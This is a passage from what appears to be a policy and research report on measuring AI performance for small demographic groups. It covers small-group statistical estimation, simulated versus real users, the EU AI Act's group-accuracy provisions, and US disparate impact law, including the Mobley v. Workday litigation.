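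If the data can't show whether a system is good enough for a group, the verdict depends on who has the burden of proof. Himmelreich and colleagues describe an "optimist", who presumes that a system is good enough for every group until the data show otherwise, and a "pessimist", who presumes that it fails some group. Suppose the standard is 95% safe answers, and one group receives 17 safe answers out of 20. The optimist passes the system, because one that just meets the standard would do this badly about 8% of the time. The pessimist would want more than 1,000 cases from that group before passing the system, even if 96% of the answers were safe.

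A regulator that sets a threshold for each group has to decide what to do when a group has too few cases to show whether a system meets it. The regulator can pass the system, but that makes it easier to pass by testing very few cases. Failing the system gives developers a reason to collect more data, but a system could then never pass for a group of six people, even with a perfect record. The remaining option is to accept a third verdict, "too few cases to tell".

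### Borrowing from similar groups

Statistical methods can improve estimates for small groups by using data from similar ones. Herlihy and colleagues developed one such method, structured regression, and tested it on hospital records of diabetes patients. The system they evaluated predicted which patients would return within 30 days, so the hospital could offer them extra care. One sample of 5,000 patients included 2,689 women and 620 women over 80, but only six Hispanic women over 80. Dividing the sample by race, age and sex produced 32 groups, and nearly half had fewer than 25 patients.

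The method has five steps:

1. Calculate the ordinary result for each group, such as the share of patients the system selects for extra care.
2. Estimate how noisy each result is. The method assumes that the noise depends only on group size, so a group of n patients has a variance of σ²/n, with the same σ² for every group.
3. Describe each group by its traits. The estimate for Hispanic women over 80 is a general starting value plus one effect for being Hispanic, one for being over 80, one for being a woman and one for that exact combination. The analyst can add other facts, such as the group's average number of earlier hospital visits.
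4. Choose the effects that minimise Σ(estimate − ordinary result)²/variance + λ × Σ|effect|. The first term keeps the estimates close to the data, especially for large groups. The second penalises every effect, so only those with good support in the data remain.
5. Choose λ, the strength of the penalty, by repeatedly fitting the model to nine-tenths of the data and checking it on the rest.

Structured regression is a compromise between estimating each group separately and using a single average, and the data determine how close the results are to either. If λ is zero, the method returns the ordinary result for each group, and if λ is very large, it gives every group the same figure.

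Structured regression needs a random sample with recorded traits, and it helps most when similar groups get similar results. To test it, Herlihy and colleagues treated 73,988 hospital admissions as the truth, drew 20 samples of 5,000 and compared the estimates with the truth on six measures. Structured regression was much more accurate than the ordinary results, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Two older methods, which pull each group's result towards the average, were about as accurate as structured regression.

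The intervals were still very wide for the rate at which the system missed patients who did return to hospital, and the analysis detected no differences between groups. Herlihy and colleagues caution that the samples were too small to be conclusive, and that detecting no difference is not evidence of equal performance.

The gain in accuracy comes from pulling unusual results towards the rest, which can hide a real failure. Suppose a system fails 20% of patients overall, groups typically differ from this by about five percentage points, and the system fails three of the six patients in one group. Empirical Bayes, one of the two older methods, would estimate that group's failure rate at about 23%, rather than the observed 50%. If the system had failed 300 of 600 patients, the estimate would be about 47%.

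Fairness gerrymandering is especially hard for structured regression to handle. In the example of Kearns and colleagues, looking at race and sex separately would lead one to expect an approval rate of 50% for Black women, but the true rate is zero. With only a few Black women in the data, structured regression would pull its estimate for them towards 50%.

*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) presents a related method that was more accurate than structured regression on two datasets and at some sample sizes on a third. The method can also combine results from several customers of the same model, who share group averages and counts but not individual records. In a test on census data from 50 US states and territories, combining results typically halved the error and improved the estimates for all but two places. A developer could use the method to study a group that is too small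 to assess at any one hospital or employer.

Khodak and colleagues warn that their estimates tend to show smaller disparities and could make a system look fairer than it is. They recommend also examining confidence intervals. A developer that reports such estimates should include the ordinary results and group sizes, so that readers can see how much the method changed the results.

### Plenty of prompts, few real users

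When a test relies on records of real people, the number of people in a group limits how much data the test can use. A hospital that has treated few Hispanic women over 80 can't create more records of them. A chatbot's developer can write more prompts or have another model write them, so 300,000 graded cases may be feasible. The developer can also use new prompts to check for false alarms. If 20 of 400 cells look bad by chance, retesting those 20 at the 5% level should leave about one that still looks bad.

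More prompts reduce random error, but they don't make simulated users behave like real ones. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using a customer service agent built on GPT-4o. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria asked the agent to do things such as return an order, and language models played the customer on the same tasks.

The agent completed 50.6% of tasks for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated customers were also less representative of the Black speakers. The agent's success rate with simulated customers differed from its rate with real ones by 11.7 percentage points for the white speakers and 20.3 for the Black speakers, averaged across levels of difficulty. In a separate test, using a different model to play the customer changed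 the agent's success rate by up to nine points.

A developer could run 10,000 simulated conversations and report a success rate with a margin of error of about one point, even though the rate was 20 points off for some users. The groups in the human study were small. Most had about 40 people, and the group of Black speakers aged 55 or over had only 22.

Real users can also fail in ways that simulated ones don't. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios to assess in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on their own, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%.

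The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with incomplete information. In one case, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Simulated patients did better than the real participants, and their results correlated only weakly with those of the participants. The models in this study are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions, but the developer would have to test them with people to find out.

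Simulations may be least reliable for unusual users. *PrivacySIM* (2026) found that a model given no description of the user defaulted to an "average user" and poorly predicted the behavior of people with stricter privacy habits. Describing the user improved these predictions. But *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) cites earlier evidence that assigning a model a persona can amplify stereotypes. A test with simulated older women might therefore measure how a chatbot treats a stereotype of them.

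Simulated users are still useful for searching hundreds of cells for problems, and a developer can then recruit real people from the groups with the worst results. But the search may miss a group that the simulation portrays inaccurately, so evidence that a model is safe for a particular group has to include real members of it. Sample size then becomes a limit again. Bean and colleagues collected 600 responses for each of the three models and for a control group, and dividing the participants by age, sex or anything else would leave fewer responses for each subgroup.

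## Group-level performance in the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, requires providers of high-risk systems to record accuracy figures for specific groups in a technical file that regulators can inspect. A system is high-risk if the Act lists its use, as it does with hiring and credit scoring, or if it is a safety part of a regulated product such as a medical device. Providers have to give these figures to customers only "when appropriate". The Act doesn't specify which groups to test, which measure to use or how large a gap between groups is too large.

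The European Parliament and Council amended the Act on 8 July through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The clauses on groups kept their wording, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). But the duties now start later, on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for listed uses, and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The legislators delayed the rules because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready.

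### Five provisions on groups

| Provision | What the provider must do | Kind of duty | Who sees the result | What the provider decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 9(9) | Consider whether the system is likely to harm under-18s and, "as appropriate", other vulnerable groups | Consider and record | Authorities, on request | Which other groups to consider, and whether to run a test |
| Article 10(2) and (3) | Examine the data for bias and use representative data | Measure (the data) | Authorities, on request | How to look for bias, and how much data is enough |
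| Article 13(3)(b)(v) | State performance for specific groups "when appropriate" | Tell | Deployers | Whether to give figures, and for whom |
| Article 15(3) | Declare the level of accuracy and the metrics | Tell | Deployers | Which metric to use |
| Annex IV, point 3 | Record accuracy for specific groups and overall | Record | Authorities, on request | Which groups and which metric |

Under Article 9, which covers risk management, providers must always consider under-18s, but they don't have to run a separate test for them. Article 9(8) requires providers to test the system before sale against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they set in advance, which stops them from picking a favourable threshold afterwards. Providers still choose the threshold, and can set one for all users together instead of one for each group.

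Article 10 requires providers to check their data for biases that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take steps against any they find. Their training and test data must also be "sufficiently representative" of the people the system is for. But if women over 50 are 5% of a company's applicants, a representative test set of 200 CVs includes only ten from this group. Article 10(3) lets providers combine several datasets to meet the requirement, so a provider could add a separate set of older women's CVs.

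Articles 13 and 15 require the provider to state in the system's instructions for use how accurate the system is and how accuracy was measured. One overall figure is enough for Article 15(3). The provider must add figures for specific groups when "appropriate", but the Act doesn't explain when that is.

The firmest wording is in Annex IV, which lists what the technical file must contain. Point 3 requires the overall accuracy and "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons or groups of persons" on whom the provider intends the system to be used. Point 2(g) requires the metrics used for "potentially discriminatory impacts", along with test logs and signed and dated test reports. Point 4 requires the provider to explain why its metrics suit the system. Annex IV therefore also creates a duty to measure, since a provider can't record figures it doesn't have.

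The provider must keep the file for ten years after the system goes on the market and give it to a national authority that makes a reasoned request. Article 21 requires the authority to treat it as confidential. For most listed uses, nobody outside the company has to read the file before the system goes on sale. According to the amending regulation, biometric systems are currently the only listed use that can require assessment by an outside body.

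None of the five provisions requires the provider to publish a result. But providers of most listed systems must also register them in a public EU database, and Annex VIII of the Act requires them to enter the instructions for use, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. The public can therefore see a group figure that appears in the instructions, but not one that appears only in the confidential technical file.

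### What a CV-screening tool would have to report

Suppose a company sells a tool that reads CVs and either passes or rejects each applicant. The company tests it on 2,000 CVs that experienced recruiters have already rated. Half the CVs are from women, and half the applicants in each group are suitable. These are the invented results:

| Group | CVs | Accuracy | Suitable applicants rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
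| Everyone | 2,000 | 91% | 9% |
| Men | 1,000 | 91% | 4% |
| Women | 1,000 | 91% | 14% |
| Women over 50 | 100 | 70% | 50% |

The tool is equally accurate for men and women but makes different mistakes. It rejects 20 suitable men and passes 70 unsuitable ones, while for women it rejects 70 suitable candidates and passes 20 unsuitable ones. It also rejects half of the suitable women over 50. That figure is based on only 50 people and has a margin of error of about ±14 percentage points, but it is still far above 9%.

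The technical file must give the overall accuracy and the accuracy for specific groups. A provider that chose men and women as its groups could report 91% overall, 91% for men and 91% for women, and satisfy the literal wording of point 3. The provider would also need a metric for discriminatory impacts, and the obvious choices would show the gap between the sexes. The tool passes 55% of men and 45% of women, and among suitable applicants it passes 96% of men and 86% of women. *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025), from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, lists both kinds of comparison as possible metrics. Neither would show the much higher rejection rate for women over 50 unless the provider examined that group separately, and the Act does not expressly require results for combinations of traits.

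The employer receives the instructions for use, which give the overall figure of 91%. Whether they also include the fact that the tool rejects 14% of suitable women depends largely on what the provider considers appropriate. Article 26 requires the employer to monitor the tool on the basis of those instructions, but doesn't require separate results for each group. An employer that knew only the overall figure couldn't compare its own results for women with the provider's.

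Job applicants receive the least information about how well a system works. The employer must tell them that it is using a high-risk system to help make the decision, but it need not tell them how well the system works for people like them. Applicants could look for the instructions in the EU database, but these would contain group figures only if the provider had included them. If an employer uses such a system on its own staff, for example to choose whom to promote, it must inform the workers and their representatives before it starts.

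Under Article 27, a public employer must also assess a hiring tool's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, as must a private company that provides public services. Other private employers don't have to do this for a hiring tool. The assessment covers the groups likely to be affected and the specific risks to them, taking into account what the provider has disclosed. The employer then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act.

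An equality body, a national organisation that helps enforce anti-discrimination law, could also obtain the full file by requesting it from the market surveillance authority. According to the amending regulation, the authority should respond without undue delay. The equality body could then see the figure for women over 50, if the company had calculated and recorded it.

### Which groups, which metric and what gap

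Annex IV refers only to the groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. The provider of a hiring tool could take this to mean applicants for warehouse jobs and applicants for office jobs, rather than women or disabled people. Article 10's reference to prohibited discrimination is a better guide. EU employment law bans discrimination by sex, race or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, so the provider has good reason to examine all of these. Examining some of them requires sensitive data, which Article 4a lets providers use for bias checks under strict conditions.

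The choice of metric is almost as open. The *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which asks for technical standards, defines accuracy as a system's ability to perform the task it was designed for, and treats "statistical accuracy" as only one possible measure. By this definition, the share of suitable applicants whom a CV tool rejects is a reasonable measure of its accuracy, and a provider that reported only the 91% figure for each sex would leave out something important. But under the Commission's request, providers still select and declare their own metrics.

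Uberti-Bona Marin (2026) argues in *The Difficult Choices Behind Rigorous AI Development and the EU AI Act* that that choice is not purely statistical, because it determines which errors matter most and who bears the risk. When a CV tool passes unsuitable people, the employer loses time interviewing them, but when it rejects suitable people, they lose a job.

The Act also sets no maximum gap between groups and no minimum number of cases. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which doesn't settle whether a tool may reject 14% of suitable women and 4% of suitable men. AESIA wants the file to include minimum acceptable values for accuracy, but the provider would set them. Equinet's *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (2025) lists "ambiguity in thresholds" as an open challenge for equality bodies.

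If a bad figure gives a provider reason to think that its system breaks the Act's requirements, the provider must still immediately fix, withdraw, disable or recall it. Nobody has defined how large a performance gap triggers that duty.

### Standards that don't exist yet

Harmonised standards could answer some of these questions. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write them at the European Commission's request. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard and, if it accurately reflects the law, submits a reference to it for publication in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard is then presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. Providers can use other methods, but must describe them in the technical file.

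The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including data, accuracy and transparency, by 31 August 2025. They missed the deadline, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, EN 18286 on quality management, which they announced in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that an earlier draft drew 1,288 comments and did not get enough votes from national members.

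EN 18286 covers quality management, meaning a provider's internal procedures for tasks such as testing and record-keeping. It can help a company organise its tests, but other standards will cover bias, data and accuracy.

The drafts most relevant to group figures are prEN 18283, on bias, and prEN 18284, on datasets, which defines ways to measure how representative data are. In February 2026, ETUC reported that the drafters were still revising both and hoped to send them to the Commission by 15 June. ETUC also said that the draft on risk management explicitly covers the needs of vulnerable people. That draft and one on transparency have since gone out for comment, as CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and *prEN 18229-1* (2026). The transparency draft has clauses on the technical file and the instructions for use, so it could clarify when group figures are "appropriate".

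Even a finished bias standard may not say how large a gap is acceptable. StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias* describes the draft as including bias that the provider and deployer do not want "according to their specification of the AI system". Read literally, this gives companies some say over which bias counts. The drafters also lacked ideas for measuring bias in June 2025, when James Davenport, who convenes the working group, marked the section on measures "help welcomed" in his slides, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*.

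Some critics doubt that standards bodies should decide such matters. *Standardised bias* raises problems of feasibility, legitimacy and fundamental rights. A technical committee has no special authority to decide how many more suitable women than suitable men a tool may reject, because that is partly a political question.

The Commission also plans guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems. Its May 2026 draft, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), covers only which systems count as high-risk.

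### Strong and weak readings of the duty

On a strong reading, every provider whose system makes judgments about people has to test it by group. Annex IV sets the minimum contents of the technical documentation, which include accuracy for specific groups. The Annex applies only "as applicable to the relevant AI system", but this could exempt only systems that don't assess people, such as software that manages a power grid. AESIA takes a similar view. Its guide recommends that providers check whether the metrics they use for overall accuracy reveal unequal results for groups defined by sensitive traits, and that they document the analysis.

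The strong reading can also apply to what providers must tell customers. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe group performance only "when appropriate", but a separate clause, without that qualifier, requires them to describe known or foreseeable circumstances that may lead to risks to fundamental rights. If a provider knows that its CV tool rejects half of the suitable women over 50, it arguably has to warn employers, even if it doesn't give the exact figure. Public employers also need this information for their own assessments, which makes it harder to argue that leaving it out is appropriate.

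"As applicable" and "when appropriate" can be read as leaving the decision to the provider. Article 10 requires the provider to examine data for bias, which is different from measuring or publishing unequal outcomes. AESIA's guide isn't legally binding, and AESIA plans to revise it to reflect the Digital Omnibus. No one outside the company has to check a CV tool's technical documentation before sale, so a poor choice of groups might go unnoticed until an authority investigates.

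The strong reading is more convincing on what the provider must record, because a CV tool exists to judge people and a provider with no group results would have nothing to enter under part of point 3. The weak reading is closer to the text on what the provider must tell employers, because the clause on group performance is explicitly conditional. Even under the strong reading, a provider could choose two large groups and a metric that makes them look equal.

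### Smaller firms, regulated products and older systems

Small and medium-sized companies can present the technical file in a simplified form. The Digital Omnibus extended this to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees. The Commission has to design the form, and outside assessment bodies have to accept it. Article 11 lets these companies simplify the elements of Annex IV rather than omit them, so some information about groups should remain. How much remains depends on the form, since one box for "performance for specific groups" would produce far less detail than a table with a row for each protected trait.

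Providers of regulated products may not have to meet some requirements at all. The Commission can limit particular requirements in Articles 9 to 15 where product law already protects people at least as well, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify which. The provider of a medical AI system might then have to follow rules on group performance in medical device law instead, if that law contains equally protective ones.

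Systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply don't have to meet them unless their design changes significantly. Under the amending regulation, the date that matters is when the first unit of that type and model went on sale. A company that started selling a CV tool to private employers in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same design for years without producing any group-level figures under the Act.

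## Disparate impact in anti-discrimination enforcement and US civil rights guidance

The EU AI Act makes providers record results by group before they sell a high-risk system. US employment law has no such general duty, but an employer can be liable if its hiring method disproportionately excludes a protected group without good justification. Employers and rejected applicants therefore have reason to want results by group.

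Disparate impact is harm that falls more heavily on a protected group under a rule that is neutral on its face, whether or not anyone intended it. Parsons Behle & Latimer's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026) gives the example of a job that requires lifting 100 pounds. The rule may exclude more women than men, and it is legal only if the business needs it. Turning women away because they are women is disparate treatment, and a claimant must prove that the employer intended it.

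The Supreme Court first accepted disparate impact claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. Duke Power required a high school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. These requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants and employees, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that good intentions did not excuse the company. In 1991, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Separate laws cover age and disability.

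### How a case proceeds

A Title VII case has three steps, which the Justice Department's legal advisers set out in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026):

1. The claimant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity".
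3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

Workforce statistics alone don't satisfy the first step. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery showed that most cannery workers were nonwhite, while most workers in other jobs were white. The Supreme Court said they had to identify the specific practice that caused the difference. For an AI hiring tool, that means separating its effect from those of other parts of the hiring process, such as where the employer advertised or who did well at interview.

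The three steps also require different evidence. The first requires selection rates by group, and the second requires evidence that the tool's scores predict job performance. The third requires results by group for a version of the tool that the employer may never have seen. With software, often only the developer can produce those results, by retraining the model and running it on the same applications.

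Age claims are easier for employers to defend against. The employer need only show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and the claimant can't win merely by pointing to a better alternative.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The usual measure for the first step is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If an employer selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the rates are 50% and 40%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8.

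Under the four-fifths rule, US enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of disparate impact, which they also call adverse impact. The ratio in this example is exactly 0.8, so the rule does not flag the result. If the employer had selected 39 women, the ratio would be 0.78 and the rule would flag the result.

The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. It is a rule of thumb for deciding what to investigate, and courts don't have to follow it. An employer can lose a case with a ratio above 0.8 or win one with a ratio below it. The Guidelines themselves say that a smaller gap can count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, and that a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. These invented results show why such exceptions are necessary:

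| Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | Flagged by the four-fifths rule? | Statistically significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.60 | Yes | No |
| 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.80 | No | No |
| 2,500 of 5,000 | 2,250 of 5,000 | 0.90 | No | Yes |
| 980 of 1,000 | 900 of 1,000 | 0.92 | No | Yes |

With ten men and ten women, selecting one more woman would raise the ratio of women's selection rate to men's from 0.6 to 0.8. Even if an employer gives every applicant the same 50% chance of selection, one sex's rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's about 56% of the time with ten applicants of each sex, and about 11% of the time with 100 of each.

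The last row shows a different weakness. The tool rejects 10% of women and 2% of men, so a woman is five times as likely to be rejected as a man, but the ratio of selection rates is about 0.92, well above 0.8. A filter that removes only a few applicants can therefore reject one group at several times the rate of another without breaching the rule.

The ratio can also miss disparities affecting people who combine traits. The CV tool in the example under the EU AI Act passed 55% of men and 45% of women, a ratio of 0.82. Its error figures imply that it passed only 30% of women over 50, a ratio to men of 0.55. In questions and answers published in 1979, the agencies said employers did not have to compare subgroups such as Black women. They reasoned that a neutral procedure with no adverse impact on any race or sex was unlikely to have one on a subgroup. Work by Kearns and colleagues on fairness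 gerrymandering gives reason to doubt this.

### Records that nobody has to send

Under the Uniform Guidelines, employers should keep records of how their selection procedures affect people by sex, race and ethnic group. For each job, they should check for adverse impact at least once a year. If they find it in the hiring process as a whole, they should record the results for each stage, such as a written test or an interview. An employer with 100 or fewer workers can keep simpler records.

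Employers need to check only groups that make up at least 2% of the local labour force or of their own relevant workforce. This threshold avoids conclusions from tiny samples, but it leaves out American Indians in much of the country.

The records stay with the employer unless someone asks for them. If an employer has no records, federal agencies may in some circumstances infer that its process had an adverse impact. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) warns employers about this inference and advises them to keep data beyond the application forms. The inference gives employers a reason to measure without requiring them to publish anything.

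The main data that employers sent to the government covered their workers, not their applicants. Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees, and federal contractors with at least 50, had filed a yearly form called the EEO-1 with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII. The form gave the number of workers by sex and race in ten broad job categories (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). Nobody could calculate an impact ratio from it because it left out rejected applicants, but the EEOC used it to set priorities and inform some investigations (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*).

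If a worker or applicant files a complaint, the EEOC can demand the employer's relevant records and subpoena them. Employers must keep hiring records for a year, or until the case ends if there is a complaint. A private claimant who sues can ask the court to order the other side to produce evidence. An applicant rejected by software may find it difficult to get this evidence, because the employer and the developer each hold part of it.

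### Mobley v. Workday

The leading case on AI hiring tools is *Mobley v. Workday*, in federal court in California. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's software. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) reports that he was rejected every time, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

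Workday argues that it is only a software vendor and made none of the decisions. But Title VII's definition of an employer includes "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday was its customers' agent, because he alleged that its software recommended some candidates and rejected others.

The judge contrasted this with an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and removes everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker isn't liable because its software takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*, notes that the court made the same distinction in May 2025, when it let applicants aged 40 and over join a nationwide age discrimination claim. The claim covers only people whose applications went through Workday's AI because an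 employer had switched it on, and excludes those an employer screened using only its own criteria.

A developer can therefore be liable alongside the employer, at least on this court's reading, if its software does part of the choosing. Both could need results by group, the developer to see what its model does and the employer to see what its own settings do.

Chang considers a weakness in the agency theory. An agent normally acts under the control of the person who hired it, but an employer can't see or direct how Workday's model scores a CV, so Workday could say it is an independent contractor. Chang replies that agency depends on the employer's right to control the agent, even if the employer rarely uses that right. An employer can cancel the contract, switch features off, audit the results or overrule a decision. Chang adds that the theory still holds after the withdrawal of EEOC guidance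 because the meaning of "agent" comes from common law. No appeals court has yet tested this argument in the case.

The age claim has a separate weakness because two federal appeals courts, as HR Dive reports, have held that only employees, not job applicants, can claim disparate impact under age discrimination law. The California court disagrees. In July 2026 Judge Lin refused to let Workday appeal this point early, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

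State law may give claimants a firmer basis. In June 2026 Judge Lin allowed claims against Workday under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act to proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that the Act makes an agent directly liable for its own part in hiring, regardless of its customers' liability. The claimants live in different places, but they allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters.

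The court has not decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up that group and to refuse the applicants' request to sue as a class over race, sex, age and disability (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). Workday says that there is no evidence its AI scored those who joined, and that each customer configures the features differently. The hearing on the class action is due on 9 March 2027.

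### Who has the evidence

Workday has tested its software for bias, but the claimants can't see the results. In May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the results, because Workday's lawyers selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday had publicly stated in an "AI Fact Sheet" that it tests for bias, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, but the judge held that mentioning the tests did not waive the privilege. Under this ruling, a developer can tell customers that it tests for bias and keep the results secret.

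The judge also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, because the customers own it. Judge Lin asked for that ruling to be reconsidered, since the data sits on Workday's servers, but the decision in July 2026 was the same. The data is in separate, password-protected accounts that Workday's contracts bar it from freely opening. The claimants can subpoena the employers, but some of those they approached told them to get the data from Workday.

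Workday did have to hand over its own EEO-1 forms and its records as a federal contractor. It uses the same AI tools to hire its own staff, so these documents could show whether it knew of possible disparities. They are a poor substitute for the test results. Workday's software processed about 1.1 billion applications across thousands of employers in the relevant period, and data on one company's workforce would reveal little about how the software treated those applications.

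The ruling gives developers a reason to run bias tests through their lawyers, and many law firms now advise it. So the threat of a lawsuit can lead companies to test more and disclose less. A legal duty to report would probably change this, since the judge protected the results partly because Workday had not submitted them to a regulator.

### What federal guidance asked for

Between 2022 and 2025, four federal documents addressed AI's effects on different groups, but they differed greatly in how much detail they called for and whether they were legally binding.

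| Document | Results by group? | From whom | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (October 2022) | Yes, and public where possible | Designers, developers and deployers | None |
| EEOC technical assistance on AI and Title VII (May 2023) | Encouraged checks of selection rates | Employers | Not binding, but explained a binding law |
| M-24-10 (March 2024) | Yes, for AI that affects people's rights | Federal agencies | Binding, with waivers |
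| M-25-21 (April 2025) | Not expressly | Federal agencies | Binding, with waivers |

The Blueprint, from the White House science office, went furthest by calling for tests before and after release that compared groups by race, sex, age, disability and other traits, using several measures. It also called for a plain-language independent evaluation that included the results of these tests. But it was a statement of principles and did not bind companies or even the government.

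The EEOC's technical assistance explained how the four-fifths rule applies to software. In its example, 48 of 80 white applicants and 12 of 40 Black applicants pass a personality test scored by an algorithm. The pass rates are 60% and 30%, so the impact ratio is 0.5. The EEOC said that an employer could be liable for a tool designed by a vendor. It suggested that employers ask the vendor whether it had checked for adverse impact, but warned that the vendor's assurance might be wrong. The document was not binding, but employers still had to follow the law it explained.

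M-24-10, a memo from the White House budget office, governed how federal agencies used AI. If an AI system affected people's rights, for example by helping to decide who got a job or a benefit, the agency had to check whether it worked significantly worse for some demographic groups and reduce any disparity that led to unlawful discrimination. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply, obtain a waiver or stop using the system. A company selling to an agency might have had to supply the results, but the memo placed the duty on the agency.

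Its replacement, M-25-21, came four months after that deadline. For "high-impact" AI, it requires testing before use, continued monitoring and an impact assessment that considers civil rights. However, it dropped the explicit instruction to look for differences between demographic groups. An agency could comply by providing a single accuracy figure and a paragraph on civil rights, although a careful agency would probably still compare groups.

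### What has changed since January 2025

The EEOC removed its AI guidance from its website on 27 January 2025, a week into President Trump's second term. The agency had relied on that guidance when it supported Mobley in court, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes. The administration also revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had told agencies to address algorithmic discrimination.

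In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 made it federal policy "to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" as far as possible and told agencies to give enforcement low priority. The EEOC later stopped investigating disparate-impact complaints. The immediate effect on AI was limited, since the EEOC had never sued an employer over its use of AI before the order, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

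In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal money. On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of Title VII, including the Uniform Guidelines, was unconstitutional. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, then removed the Guidelines from its regulations but kept the requirement that selection methods be job-related.

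The EEOC has continued in the same direction. In October 2026 it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on job applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). It has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). In December it voted 2–1 to end the EEO-1 form after 60 years (Hsu, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*).

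None of this changes Title VII, because only Congress can repeal the 1991 provisions and only the courts can strike them down. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the Justice Department's opinion lacks the force of law, so private claimants can still sue. But the firm expects employers to use the opinion's arguments in court. The opinion also leaves age discrimination law alone, and the only group claim the court has allowed so far in Mobley's case is based on age.

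### What states require

State law has become more important as federal enforcement has receded, but most of it also stops short of requiring reports by group.

California's employment rules on automated decision systems took effect in October 2025. Employers must keep data from these systems for four years. The rules don't require a bias test, but a court can consider whether an employer ran one, how good and recent it was, what the results were and how the employer responded. An employer that never tested, or that found a problem and ignored it, may therefore be in a weaker position.

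Since January 2026, Illinois employers have been liable if their use of AI in hiring has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. They must tell applicants and workers that they use it, but they don't have to publish results. An older Illinois law on video interviews does require a report. An employer that relies only on AI analysis of a video to decide whom to invite for an in-person interview must tell the state each year the race and ethnicity of those it invited, those it did not and those it hired. The state can calculate impact ratios from these figures. The duty doesn't apply if a person also takes part in the decision.

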